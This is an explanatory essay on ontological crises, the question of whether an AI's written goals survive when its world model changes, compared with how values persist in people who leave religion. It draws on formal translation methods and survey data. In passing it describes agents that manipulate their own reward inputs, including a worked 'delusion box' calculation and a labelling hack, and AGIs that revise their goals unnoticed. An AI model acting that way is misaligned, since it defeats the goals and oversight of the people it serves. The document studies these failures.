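# What human belief loss does and does not show about AI goals when a world model is revised

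## How belief loss in people came to be compared with AI goals

The term "ontological crisis" comes from AI research. It describes an agent whose goal refers to something that its picture of the world no longer contains. For example, a programmer may give a machine a goal, and the machine may later adopt a better theory of the world in which nothing matches the words of the goal. People also revise their picture of the world, and writers on AI have used the loss of belief in God as one example. Former believers often seem to keep much of their old morality, which some writers take as a sign that an AI system's goals could also survive a change of concepts.

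One such believer wrote *A path out of insufficient views*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The author grew up as a Christian in the United States and took the faith seriously. A world history class in the first year of high school covered the other major religions, and the overlap between them convinced the author that people had made them all up. The author was an atheist by the end of school, and describes what followed as a conversion to science and secular humanism.

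The comparison uses an imaginary robot that Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular LessWrong contributor, described in *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012). The robot collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects that obey school physics, plus crude psychology for the people and pets, and its goal is a function that takes those objects as input. A prankster then upgrades the robot's model to modern particle physics. The goal function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours but receives particles, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

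The student found a new creed, but the robot stopped. Whether we can learn anything about the robot from the student's recovery depends on what the two have in common, which is hard to discuss without a few definitions.

### What a commitment can owe to a belief

A *world model* is an agent's internal picture of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. The model's *ontology* is the set of things and categories it contains. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes that people mostly think in terms of objects that last through time and have properties and relations, and that the list of objects keeps changing. People once explained fire and disease by spirits and curses, later by phlogiston and miasmas, and now by oxidation and bacteria. A *world-model revision* is a change of this kind to the ontology.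 Learning that the garden has fewer sparrows than last year is not one, because sparrows were already in the ontology and remain there.

A *commitment* is a lasting disposition to act on a value, rule or goal. It shows in conduct as well as in words, so someone who still calls theft wrong but has begun to steal has lost the commitment. A *grounding belief* is a belief that a person or system gives, or would give, as the reason for a commitment. This definition leaves open whether the commitment actually depends on the belief, which matters because commitments can depend on beliefs in different ways.

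Some commitments are about the thing a person believes in. If she wants to please God and there is no God, nothing she does can please him. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, a contributor named Thane Ruthenis compared a believer who learns this to a child who comes home looking forward to a cake and learns that his mother had no time to bake it. The child still values cake, but he now knows that the world holds less of what he wants, and he will turn to other things or bake one himself. Ruthenis thought the former believer was in the same position. The comparison works for someone who wants other things too. Another contributor replied with the example of a robot that cares only about pleasure and then discovers that no being in its universe, itself included, has any experiences. Such a robot has nothing left to pursue. Ruthenis agreed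 that the universe is worthless for that agent.

Other commitments have the belief as their justification. A person may refrain from stealing because God forbids it. Her commitment concerns other people's property, so she can still act on it in a world without God, but she has lost her reason for it. One of Ruthenis's critics thought the cake comparison fails here, because the cake's value to the child does not presuppose that the cake exists, while for many religious people God's existence is what makes other things good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, discusses the strict version of this view in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a reference site he helped create. On a divine command theory, "good" just means what God wants. Someone who holds the theory and concludes that there is no God can mourn the gap forever, find the nearest thing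 to a god and base the theory on that, or drop the theory, return to the feelings and intuitions she had before adopting it, and fit those to the world as she now understands it. Yudkowsky expects most people to find the last option the most appealing, because a mistake about the facts produced the theory. He grants that each option is consistent on its own terms, so wanting to be consistent gives no reason to choose one over another.

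A belief can also cause a commitment without being a person's reason for keeping it. A man who went to church as a boy may still visit sick neighbours every week without thinking of God. If he loses his faith, he loses no reason for the visits, because his reasons did not depend on it. The same happens in whole societies. Yudkowsky remarks that Christian theology seems to have helped bring about explicit opposition to slavery, a conviction many people now hold without the theology.

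In real lives, the different ways a belief can relate to a commitment are mixed together, and the person may not know which applies. Someone who says "I don't steal because God forbids it" may be accurately describing what restrains her, or she may be giving a respectable explanation for a habit she would have had anyway. The difference matters greatly for a comparison with AI. If the belief only caused the commitment, then keeping the commitment after losing the belief shows that habits can outlast whatever started them. Nobody doubted that, and it is little evidence about an AI goal whose meaning depends on a concept missing from the revised world model. The more informative cases are those in which the belief was still supporting the commitment when the person lost it.

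AI systems can have any of these relations to their world models. The coin robot's goal is about coins. A chatbot that refuses a request and cites its developer's policy is at least offering a justification. A polite manner that a language model picked up from its training text has a cause but, as far as anyone can tell, no reason.

### Deletion and re-description

Revisions also differ in what happens to the old concept. In a *deletion*, the agent finds that a thing does not exist, as happened with spirits and curses, while in a *re-description* it finds that the thing exists but needs to be described in other terms. Ngo gives the example of absolute space and time, concepts that people still use but now understand to be only approximations of something more sophisticated.

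Yudkowsky uses heat to explain re-description. Suppose that people valued warmth for its own sake, and physicists then showed that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People could despair because fundamental physics has no heat in it. Or they could conclude that warm water has always consisted of jostling particles, and go on liking it. But caloric, the fluid that earlier physicists took heat to be, does not exist. Someone who thought caloric was what made warmth good would have to give up that theory, though she could still value warmth. A single discovery can therefore re-describe one thing in an ontology and remove another.

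The student and the robot have different problems. The student now believes that the word "God" refers to nothing. The robot's coins are still under the sofa and consist of particles, as they always did. They only seem to the robot to have disappeared, because its new model describes them as particles and it has no rule for recognising a coin in a list of particles.

A commenter under Dai's essay thought it far harder to cope with learning that part of one's ontology is unreal than with learning that it is not fundamental. If that is right, the human evidence would be encouraging, since people would have coped with the harder case. Dai, however, doubted that removing only the gods from an ontology amounts to much of a crisis.

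### Where the comparison came from

The term *ontological crisis* goes back to a short 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* considers machines whose programmers write the goal by hand. It assumes that the goal is a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, which the agent tries to make high. In de Blanc's example, an agent with a classical model of physics has to keep a region of space at a set temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If its world model is replaced with a quantum one, atoms are no longer fundamental and the new ontology may not include them at all, so the agent has no way to work out how good any state is.

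De Blanc sketched a method for translating the old goal by matching the states of the two models, and acknowledged that it was ad hoc. In his closing remarks, he wrote that humans have ontological crises too, and that researchers should find out "what cognitive algorithms humans use" to get through them. He thought that knowing how people reinterpret their values when their concepts change might help anyone who wants to build agents that serve human values. He did not give an example of a human crisis.

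Contributors to the LessWrong wiki called a believer's loss of faith in God "a clear example" of an ontological crisis. In their account, the believer's motivations and goals suddenly become obsolete, perhaps even nonsense, and the person goes through a deep crisis and has to rebuild their preferences to suit the new world view. The AI Alignment Forum has a copy of the entry, *Ontological Crisis*, and its edit history shows that a user named pedrochaves was working on the text in September 2012. The example was there by that December, when Dai cited it to disagree with it.

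The comparison entered the discussion as a warning. After describing the believer, the wiki's contributors listed what could go wrong with an artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work). The system might keep using its old goals in a world they no longer fit, which in the worst case could threaten human survival. It might become unable to deal with the world at all, and so be harmless. It might also revise its goals into something dangerous without its makers noticing in time.

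Ruthenis drew the opposite lesson from very similar material. In the LessWrong discussion, he pointed out that people did not stop caring about one another when they came to see human beings as collections of atoms instead of immortal souls. They restated what they cared about. He concluded that real values are "fully robust to ontology shifts", and then wondered whether robustness might be what makes something a value. If it is, no former believer could count as evidence against his conclusion, because any commitment that vanished along with a belief would be classed as never having been a value. The claim is worth testing only if the observer identifies a person's commitments before the belief is lost, and does so from the person's behavior.

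Ngo's position is somewhere in between. He lists the move from theism to atheism among the big ontological shifts, along with changes of mind about free will and consciousness. He treats it as an open question how far people who start with similar values will diverge as they rework those values, and how far people who start with very different values will converge.

### The inference

Spelled out, the hopeful argument runs as follows.

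1. Some people have moral commitments that they justify by a belief in God.
2. Some of these people come to believe that there is no God, which is a revision of their world model.
3. Their commitments often survive the revision.
4. Whatever keeps those commitments in place would also be at work in an AI system that revises its world model.
5. Therefore an AI system's goals are likely to survive when the system revises the concepts that those goals use.

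The premise about survival is an empirical matter, and "survive" is ambiguous. It could mean that a former believer says the same things as before, does the same things, or does them for a new reason. Ngo mentions an agent that accepts a new ontology but pretends to have the old one and keeps acting on its old values. He calls that unreasonable, yet anyone who looked only at the agent's conduct would see no change. Survival is also not always welcome, and the outcome that the wiki's contributors feared most was an AI system whose old goals persist after they have stopped fitting the world.

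The argument's least supported premise is the one that extends it from people to AI systems. There are at least three reasons to suspect that people have things that sustain their commitments which an AI system may lack.

*Affective reward* is pleasure, distress and other bodily feeling that teaches a person what to seek and avoid. Someone who feels sick after hurting a friend does so whether or not they believe in a god. Ngo thinks that evolved instincts and emotions largely determine human values, and that these work with a more primitive ontology than the rest of the brain does. A new theory of the world may leave them unchanged. Yudkowsky adds that people cannot rewrite their own code, so someone who has argued himself into valuing nothing still has his old feelings and may "snap out of it". Machines can have something comparable. De Blanc noted that a designer can avoid the problem by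 defining the goal over the agent's inputs, because the possible inputs stay the same when the theories change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, has such a goal because it maximises the signal on a reward channel. De Blanc rejected the idea because the signal only stands in for the changes in the world that the designer wants, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. He also observed that humans and other animals rely on this kind of learning only in part.

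*Social reinforcement* is the approval, blame, habit and shared practice through which other people keep a commitment in place. A woman who stops believing in God and starts stealing still faces her neighbours, her mother and the police. An AI system has none of these, at least in the ordinary sense. Its developers do correct it, largely through further training, but it is not obvious how closely that resembles the steady pressure of other people's expectations.

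*Explicit goal specification* means stating an AI system's goal in a formula, an instruction or a written document. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* gives the purest example, a machine with a hand-coded goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its goal of maximizing the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms looks about as precise as a goal can be. But the machine's way of representing "carbon atoms" may change, leaving it with nothing to count. Few people hold their morals in a form exact enough to break like that. A child learns honesty from many examples, most of which don't mention God, and can fall back on them if the religious reason for honesty fails. Today's language models fall somewhere in between. Their developers give them written instructions, but much of their conduct comes from training on text and examples, and no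 one has written it down as a formula. A model that works out what to do from the wording of a document could fail as the diamond machine does when a key word loses its meaning. If training produced the conduct and the document only describes it, losing the word might change very little.

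## Theory: what happens to a written goal when its concepts change

When a goal is written as a formula, we can work out exactly how a change of concepts affects it, which nobody can do for a person's morals. The paper in which de Blanc introduced the idea of an ontological crisis also gives a procedure for translating a goal from an old world model to a new one, with an example small enough to check by hand. The procedure works fairly well when the new model describes the same things in different terms. We need a few more calculations to see what it does when the new model removes something the goal refers to, which is the former believer's situation.

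### Translating the goal

De Blanc uses finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of states that the agent cannot see directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensation that depends on the new state. Chance may play a part in both the move and the sensation, so the model consists of tables of probabilities. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each current state (column) to each next state (row). Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensation in each state. The possible actions and sensations stay the same when the model changes, because they belong to the agent's body and not to its theory of the world.

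The agent begins with an old model, O₀, and a utility function, U, that gives each old state a number. It then adopts a new model, O₁, whose states have no utilities. De Blanc's remedy is a map, φ (phi), that translates each new state into old ones. The translation can be uncertain, so a new state might count as 70 per cent one old state and 30 per cent another. The translated goal, U∘φ, applies φ and then U, so a new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those percentages.

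A random map would also give the agent a usable goal, but one with little connection to the original. De Blanc therefore requires that two models that differ only in the names of their states translate perfectly into each other, and that two nearly identical models translate nearly perfectly. To achieve this, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new ones, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict what an action will do, the agent can look up the result in the new tables, or it can translate its present state into old terms, look up the result in the old tables and translate that back. With good maps, the two answers nearly agree. The same must hold in the other direction, and both models must lead the agent to expect the same sensations.

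He measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), a number for how badly one probability distribution, Q, stands in for another, P. It is zero when they match, and it grows without limit as Q comes to rule out something that happens under P. The agent picks the maps that make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

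The terms in T compare predictions about states, added up over all the actions, and the terms in A compare sensations. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the A terms, which does not fit the sizes of the tables. The version above follows the paper's verbal description.)

In the LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm was at least premature. Another liked the idea of matching the models but asked why the method used this divergence, which gives a different result when P and Q are swapped. De Blanc conceded that his method would take too much computation for large models.

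### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc used a simple search that starts from random maps and improves them bit by bit. It settled on different answers in different runs, and the best of ten gave this φ:

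| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column translates one new place. The two ends translate into the old ends, and the places next to them translate into the places next to the old ends. The new middle place is two steps from both ends. No old place was, so the middle translates into about half of old place 2 and half of old place 3. The corridor is symmetrical, so the gap between 0.503 and 0.496 probably comes from the search.

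The agent's goal gave old place 4 a utility of 1 and every other place 0. After translation, new place 5 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, so the agent should still stand at the right end. The translation preserves the goal exactly, partly because the agent can see when it is at that end. Any φ that translated the right end into something else would predict the wrong sensation, which would make its total worse.

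De Blanc's table also shows what happens to other goals, though he does not work through them. If the agent had wanted to stand at old place 2, its translated utilities would be the second row of the table: 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0. The goal has spread over two places, one worth 1 and the other about half as much. If walking does not reduce its utility, the agent will still go to place 2. But suppose each step reduces its utility by 0.6 and the agent is one step from its goal. In the old corridor it would have taken the step, because it would gain 1. In the new one it is at the middle place, where another step would gain only 0.497, so it stays there.

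A goal that gives each place a graded value is preserved better. If the old places are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new ones are worth 1, 2, 2.494, 3 and 4, and the agent still wants to be as far to the right as possible. So the same revision can leave one goal intact and make another less precise.

De Blanc also says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the four old places, each of which returns as itself with a probability of at least 0.85. The new middle place returns as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise mostly as one of its neighbours, because the old model did not include it.

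### Deleting a term

Every place in the old corridor has a counterpart in the new one, but a deleted concept has none. As an example of deletion, suppose an agent values each act by its effect on people's welfare, and adds 100 if God commands the act. The numbers are invented. Fasting is commanded and slightly reduces welfare, while helping a stranger is commanded and increases it. Rest is not commanded and has no effect on welfare.

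| Act | Effect on welfare | Value before the loss of belief | Value after | Value after, with no welfare term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting | −1 | 99 | −1 | 0 |
| Helping a stranger | +5 | 105 | 5 | 0 |
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the agent loses its belief, fasting and helping both rank far above rest. Afterwards no act earns the 100. Fasting drops below rest, but helping stays above it because the welfare term still counts in its favor. If the rule had no welfare term, all three acts would tie at 0, and the agent's choice would depend on how its programmer had told it to break ties.

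This predicts that a commitment will survive the loss of the belief it was based on if something else also supports it, and will otherwise fade. Surveys of people who have left a religion can help test this, because they record which moral values decline.

A commitment may also survive the loss in a weaker form. In these sums, helping beats rest by 105 before the loss and by 5 after it. If a new burden on the agent reduced the value of helping by 20, the agent would have helped before the loss but not after it. A person who worked like this would still say that helping strangers is good, and would still help them when it was easy, so a questionnaire might find no change.

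An agent that thinks God exists with probability p expects fasting to be worth 100p − 1, which is more than rest whenever p is above 1 per cent, so it still fasts at 5 per cent. By the definitions used here it has not yet had a revision, because its ontology still contains God and only its estimate has changed. People who give up fasting while they still think God may well exist are not following this rule. Without the welfare term, any probability above zero puts fasting ahead of rest. An agent with a single goal could therefore go on acting on an old ontology that it had almost entirely stopped believing in, because it had no other goal to weigh. A second support, such as the welfare term, can help an agent drop a commitment that no longer makes sense as well as keep one that does.

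All of this assumes that the supports for a commitment add together. For the believer whom one of Ruthenis's critics described, they would multiply. He would value an act at its effect on welfare, times 1 if God exists and 0 if he does not. If helping a stranger was worth 5 before he lost his belief, it would be worth 0 afterward, even though welfare is part of the formula. A second support protects a commitment only if it still counts when the first is gone, and people may not know whether their own supports add or multiply.

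De Blanc does not discuss such a case, but his procedure can be applied to a simple one. Suppose the old model has two hidden states, one in which God is pleased and one in which he is displeased. Keeping a commandment leads to the first and breaking one leads to the second, but the agent's sensations are the same in both. The agent gets 100 in the first state and 0 in the second. The new model has only one state, which φ has to translate into a mixture of the two old ones. The matching total is smallest when the mixture is half and half, so the new state is worth 50. Nothing the agent does can change that, so it is indifferent, like the agent that lost its only term.

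Suppose the old model also holds that the church is full when God is pleased and empty when he is not. In the new model, the church fills and empties for ordinary reasons, but the same acts fill it. The two models differ only in the names of their states, so the procedure translates between them perfectly and assigns the whole 100 to a full church. An agent that no longer believes in God would work as hard as before to fill the church. A designer who wanted God pleased would call this a failure, but a designer who cared about the congregation and had used God's pleasure as a shorthand for it would be satisfied.

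The procedure treats the two cases differently because it matches states by the part they play in prediction. Each column of φ must add up to 1, so every new state translates into something in the old model, and the procedure cannot mark the thing a goal was about as nonexistent. The result depends on whether the new model still separates the states that the old goal ranked differently, which is not quite the same as the difference between re-description and deletion.

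### Concepts with one heir, several or none

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong, a former senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, uses "model splintering" to mean the breakdown of the concepts on which someone has built a goal. He calls extending the goal past that breakdown "concept extrapolation". He places revisions on a continuum, from painting a car a new colour, when it is obviously still a car, to changing the ontology so much that it is unclear what to do.

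In Armstrong's account, a concept may have one real heir. The concept of energy changed with relativity, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. A concept may also have several heirs. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and to the study of how hot things feel. Some concepts, such as the ancient Greek elements, have no real heir. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that people still talk about air and fire and mostly agree about which is which. Armstrong asked him about earth, and whether the gas on another planet is air. He did grant that one old prediction carried over, since a stone thrown into a pond still sinks.

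In the corridor example, the right end has one counterpart in the revised world model, and the second place has two, of unequal value. The god that doesn't affect the agent's sensations has no counterpart in the revised model.

Concepts with several successors are especially awkward for goals, because the agent may have learned the goal in a setting where the successors always coincided. On the AXRP podcast, Armstrong described an AI system trained on pictures of people, with "happy" written on every smiling face and "sad" on the others. Its reward depended on the picture's label. It then became able to change the writing, and produced unsmiling faces marked "happy". Nothing in the original pictures could show whether the reward was for the smile or for the word. Similarly, someone may grow up learning that God commands kindness and that kindness is good for people. As long as God's commands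 and people's good always agree, neither she nor anyone else can tell which she is committed to.

Armstrong's advice for such cases is that the system should generate several candidate goals and then be cautious among them, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. A world that scores 10 on each of two candidates then beats one that scores 19 on one and 1 on the other, although both total 20. Filan pointed out that this fails if the candidates are exact opposites, since no world is good by both. Armstrong agreed, but thought that a person whose values were about to reverse would usually have given some sign of it. He does not claim that extrapolation always works, since his formal version allows toy cases in which it succeeds and others in which it is hopeless, and he thinks the question is mainly one for experiment. As a moral example of success, he cites the claim that "all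 men are created equal", which did not originally cover women's votes but which he thinks led fairly directly to the suffragettes.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept is certain to have a successor in a new world model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Bob can choose any variable that accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Alice wants a guarantee that, whichever one he chooses, anyone who knows its value could work out the value of hers.

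Alice gets her guarantee if her variable meets two conditions. First, it must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that once she knows its value, learning about one part tells her nothing more about the other. Second, each part alone must reveal it. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the details of one portion tell us almost nothing about the details of a distant one. The guarantee follows because whatever both parts reveal is something they have in common, and Bob's variable has to contain everything they have in common, so it contains Alice's. The second condition is also necessary, because Bob can use either part as his variable, and Alice's guarantee covers that choice only if each part reveals her variable.

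The result tolerates small errors. In one worked example, a person tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two batches nearly always agree. For someone who knows only the coin's bias, the average uncertainty about her answer is then at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss.

The coin robot's coins look like good candidates for the theorem's guarantee, because either the sight or the feel of a coin is enough to identify it. Other people's distress may be a candidate too, since it shows in both the face and the voice. The theorem gives no guarantee for the concept of God, at least for a believer who thinks that no single piece of evidence settles whether God exists, though the concept might still translate. The theorem also assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions about the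 two parts, and a person who loses a faith has often changed her mind about what will happen, for instance after a prayer or after death. Even when an agent is guaranteed to be able to translate a concept, it may not use the translation in its goal.

### Goals about the agent's own inputs

An agent like AIXI, whose goal concerns only its own inputs, avoids the crisis but may learn to manipulate those inputs, as de Blanc feared. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) explains how that would happen, using an argument from Ring and Orseau. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes.

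Suppose the largest possible reward is 1 and honest work gives 0.8 on average. Let P be the agent's confidence that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P, since it gives a reward of 1 whenever it works. Leaving it alone is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). The box is therefore the better choice once P passes about 0.83, and the agent can become as sure as it likes that the box exists by exploring its surroundings. Hibbard compares this to an experiment in which rats neglected eating to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.

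Hibbard proposes defining an agent's goal over its learned model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He is content because he thinks they are content, and a film that deceived his eyes would not help him look after them. He then describes a small artificial agent that sees two features of its world and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses a third, hidden one. The agent can fake its own observations but chooses not to, because that would make its guesses worse. The argument depends on the world being partly random. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would have no further reason to look. Hibbard says he has shown this for examples but has not proved it for a broad class of agents.

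The crisis returns with this solution because a designer cannot know in advance what the agent's learned model will contain. She has to write a description and hope that something in the model fits it. One of Hibbard's examples is a goal that is worth 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 when he is not. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent either fails or keeps searching for something that does. Hibbard thinks that in our world, designers can usually write descriptions that will fit.

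People seem to have some goals about their own inputs and others about things in the world. If a woman prays for the calm it brings, her goal can survive the loss of her belief in God as long as the calm still comes. A drug might serve her just as well. If she prays to please God, her goal depends on that belief. Hibbard supposes that people form models of the world and then attach their motives to things in those models, such as their mothers. On that view, much of what people care about is vulnerable when their models change.

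### What writing the goal down changes

The commitment to helping strangers survived because someone had written a welfare term into the formula. An agent that acts only on a formula has only the supports written into it, whereas a person's stated reason for a commitment may leave some out. If a believer says she helps strangers because God commands it, and keeps helping after she loses her faith, her conduct shows that her rule had at least one term she didn't mention. Her case is therefore weak evidence about an AI system whose designers wrote only one term into its goal, and better evidence about a system whose goal has several independent sources.

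Designers can write fuller descriptions. Hibbard would let a description include text, pictures, sounds and tables of numbers, so that an agent could recognise John Smith from his photograph if his address had changed. This helps an agent find a thing that its new model describes differently, as the coin robot needs to do, but it doesn't help if there is nothing to find. For a deletion, the designer needs a further term, or a clause about what to do when the description fits nothing, and she can only write such a clause for a failure she has thought of.

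The formula also needs a translation rule, because U assigns a value to a new state only through φ, which comes from a matching procedure that a programmer chose. De Blanc suggested that a programmer could write the goal for one model she understands and, before anyone switches the agent on, have software translate it into all the other models the agent might adopt. He also considered giving the agent a single large model with utilities for only some of its states, and letting it generalise to the rest. Such an agent's goal would depend partly on the utilities its programmer wrote and partly on how it generalises, which she did not write, so it would be more like a person or one of today's language models.

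## Surveys and panel studies of people who left a religion

If the calculations in the fasting example apply to people at all, a believer who loses her faith should keep the commitments that have other support and drop those that had none. Most of the relevant survey data come from comparing people who have a religion, people who left one, and people who never had one. Researchers often call the second group "dones" and the third "nones", but pollsters use "nones" for everyone without a religion, so "leavers" and "the never religious" are clearer.

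The never religious matter as much to the comparison as believers do, because their answers show how strongly people hold a value without religious support. Suppose believers rate kindness at 5.3 out of 6, leavers at 5.2 and the never religious at 5.1. Most leavers would probably have valued kindness whatever their past, but without the third score they would seem to have kept a religious value. Leavers show a *religious residue* when their answers are closer to believers' answers than those of the never religious are. Any score between those of the other two groups meets this definition, even one nine tenths of the way from the believers' score to that of the never religious, so we need to know how large a residue is as well as whether there is one.

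### Giving and volunteering

Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues ran three studies for *Religious residue* (2021). The first was a survey of 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21 per cent of whom were formerly religious. In all three places, believers scored highest, leavers next and the never religious lowest on religiosity, on how helpful they thought they were, and on how much they wanted everyone in a group to do well. Young (2020) summarises the results for the British Psychological Society in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*.

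The researchers then tested behavior in a preregistered study of 1,626 people from the same places, with equal numbers of believers, leavers and people who had never been religious. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and offer 5 to 15 minutes for another survey. Believers donated the most, followed by leavers and then the never religious. Believers also offered the most time, with no clear difference between the other two groups.

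Young points out that participants had answered questions about their religious identity first. This may have reminded believers and leavers of religion and its demands shortly before they decided how much to give. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely, because participants answered many other questions too. Asking half of them about religion last would have shown whether the order affected their giving.

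The largest study used annual surveys of 31,604 registered voters in New Zealand between 2009 and 2017. Religious people were about twice as likely to volunteer as people without a religion. Volunteers who left religion in a given year were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

That comparison is not enough to show that leaving has little effect. Suppose 100 volunteers leave their religion in a year and 30 of them stop volunteering. Most have carried on, but if only 10 in every 100 volunteers who stay religious stop that year, leavers stop three times as often. If 30 in 100 of those who stay religious also stop, leaving has made no difference. Young adds that many people without a religion volunteer, and that being a volunteer may be an identity in its own right. If so, that identity is a second support for the commitment, besides religion.

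*Civic Lessons That Last?* (Lim and Wiertz, 2024) examined how a religious youth leads to later volunteering. It used the National Study of Youth and Religion, which surveyed the same young Americans in four waves, from adolescence into their twenties. Attending services when young increased adult volunteering only in activities that religious groups organised, and mostly by making people more likely to be religious as adults. A religious identity in youth affected volunteering not only through adult religiosity but also in other ways, and its effect on secular volunteering may last in people who are no longer religious. For example, a woman who served meals at her church would probably stop when she left it, but if she had come to see herself as someone who helps, she might serve them somewhere else.

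### Morals and values

*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) examines the five "moral foundations", a standard list of moral concerns: care, fairness, group loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. In samples of 312 and 957 people, believers endorsed the foundations most, leavers less and the never religious least, a pattern the researchers call a stairstep. They found a residue again among 2,071 adolescents and young adults over four waves. Two of the researchers wrote in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that fairness was the one exception to the stairstep, since leavers supported it about as much as believers did. They also say that the residue can decay: the longer ago people left, the more their morals and values resemble those of the never religious.

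Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, did the same for the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used model. They followed members of the National Study of Youth and Religion for 10 to 11 years. Leavers fell between believers and the never religious on security, conformity and tradition, which Schwartz groups as conservation values. Benevolence had a similar pattern, but the difference between leavers and the never religious was not statistically significant. The residue was strongest among former evangelical Protestants and smaller and less consistent among people who had left other traditions. Schwadel suggests this is because evangelicals take part more and hear more of their religion's message.

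Leavers did not fall in the middle on every value. In *'Residue effect'* (Gayman, 2021), they endorsed self-direction, hedonism and achievement more than the never religious did. Religious people usually care less than others about hedonism and self-direction, so on those two values leavers seem to have moved past the never religious. The researchers guessed that leavers were enjoying freedoms their religion had restricted, but said this needed testing.

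Saroglou, Karim and Day (2020), in *Personality and values of deconverts*, found a different pattern in Belgium. They classed people as leavers if their family had given them a religious education but they did not believe in God when surveyed. The table gives average ratings for 126 believers with a religious education, 123 leavers, and 123 nonbelievers without a religious education. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the gap between leavers and the third group as a share of the gap between believers and the third group.

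| Rating | Believers | Leavers | Never religious | Share of the gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition (out of 6) | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 | 8% |
| Conformity (out of 6) | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 | 20% |
| Security (out of 6) | 4.22 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 51% |
| Benevolence (out of 6) | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 | 58% |
| Importance of spirituality (out of 7) | 5.77 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 26% |

The Belgian leavers had lost nearly all of the believers' extra attachment to tradition. When the researchers separated the effect of current belief in God from that of a religious upbringing, only current belief predicted how much people valued tradition and conformity.

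The larger percentages for security and benevolence are less impressive than they look. Believers and the never religious differ by only 0.19 points on benevolence, so leavers could not have lost much. The groups also differ in average age (40 for believers, 32 for leavers and 25 for the never religious). When the researchers controlled for age and gender, the difference in security was no longer significant, while the difference in benevolence became clearer. They conclude that a religious education contributes something to benevolence. Their sample began with one researcher's acquaintances, and about four fifths of participants were women, so the exact figures may not hold for Belgians in general.

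American leavers therefore kept some of the believers' attachment to tradition and conformity, while Belgian leavers kept very little. The two groups differed in country, church and age, and also in how leaving was defined. The Americans had stopped naming a religion, and the Belgians said they did not believe in God.

### Political views

Van Tongeren, Sam Hardy and two colleagues also looked for a residue in politics. Petrova (2025), in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion*, describes the possibilities they considered. Leavers might stay fairly conservative, which would be a residue. They might instead adopt the views of people who were never religious, or react against their past and become more liberal than that group.

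*Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) reports on eight samples totaling 11,017 people. Six of the samples consisted of 7,089 adults from the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. Leavers were more liberal than believers, and in the pooled data from the six samples, leavers were also more liberal than people who had never been religious. In the National Study of Youth and Religion, leavers had about the same politics as the never religious, however long ago they had left.

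The remaining 1,857 participants were adolescents and young adults who had answered questions about both religion and politics several times. Leaving religion tended to come before the move to the left, and the researchers found no significant effect in the other direction. They measured politics with a single question, on a scale from conservative to liberal, so people who left religion may have kept conservative views on particular issues.

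The reaction against religion may depend on how threatening it seems. Among 3,594 non-religious Americans in a 2021 survey, those from Christian homes were more likely than the others to support abortion rights and criminal justice reform, and to see conservative Christians as a threat to American society. Among people who saw little threat, those with a Christian past were not significantly more or less conservative than the others.

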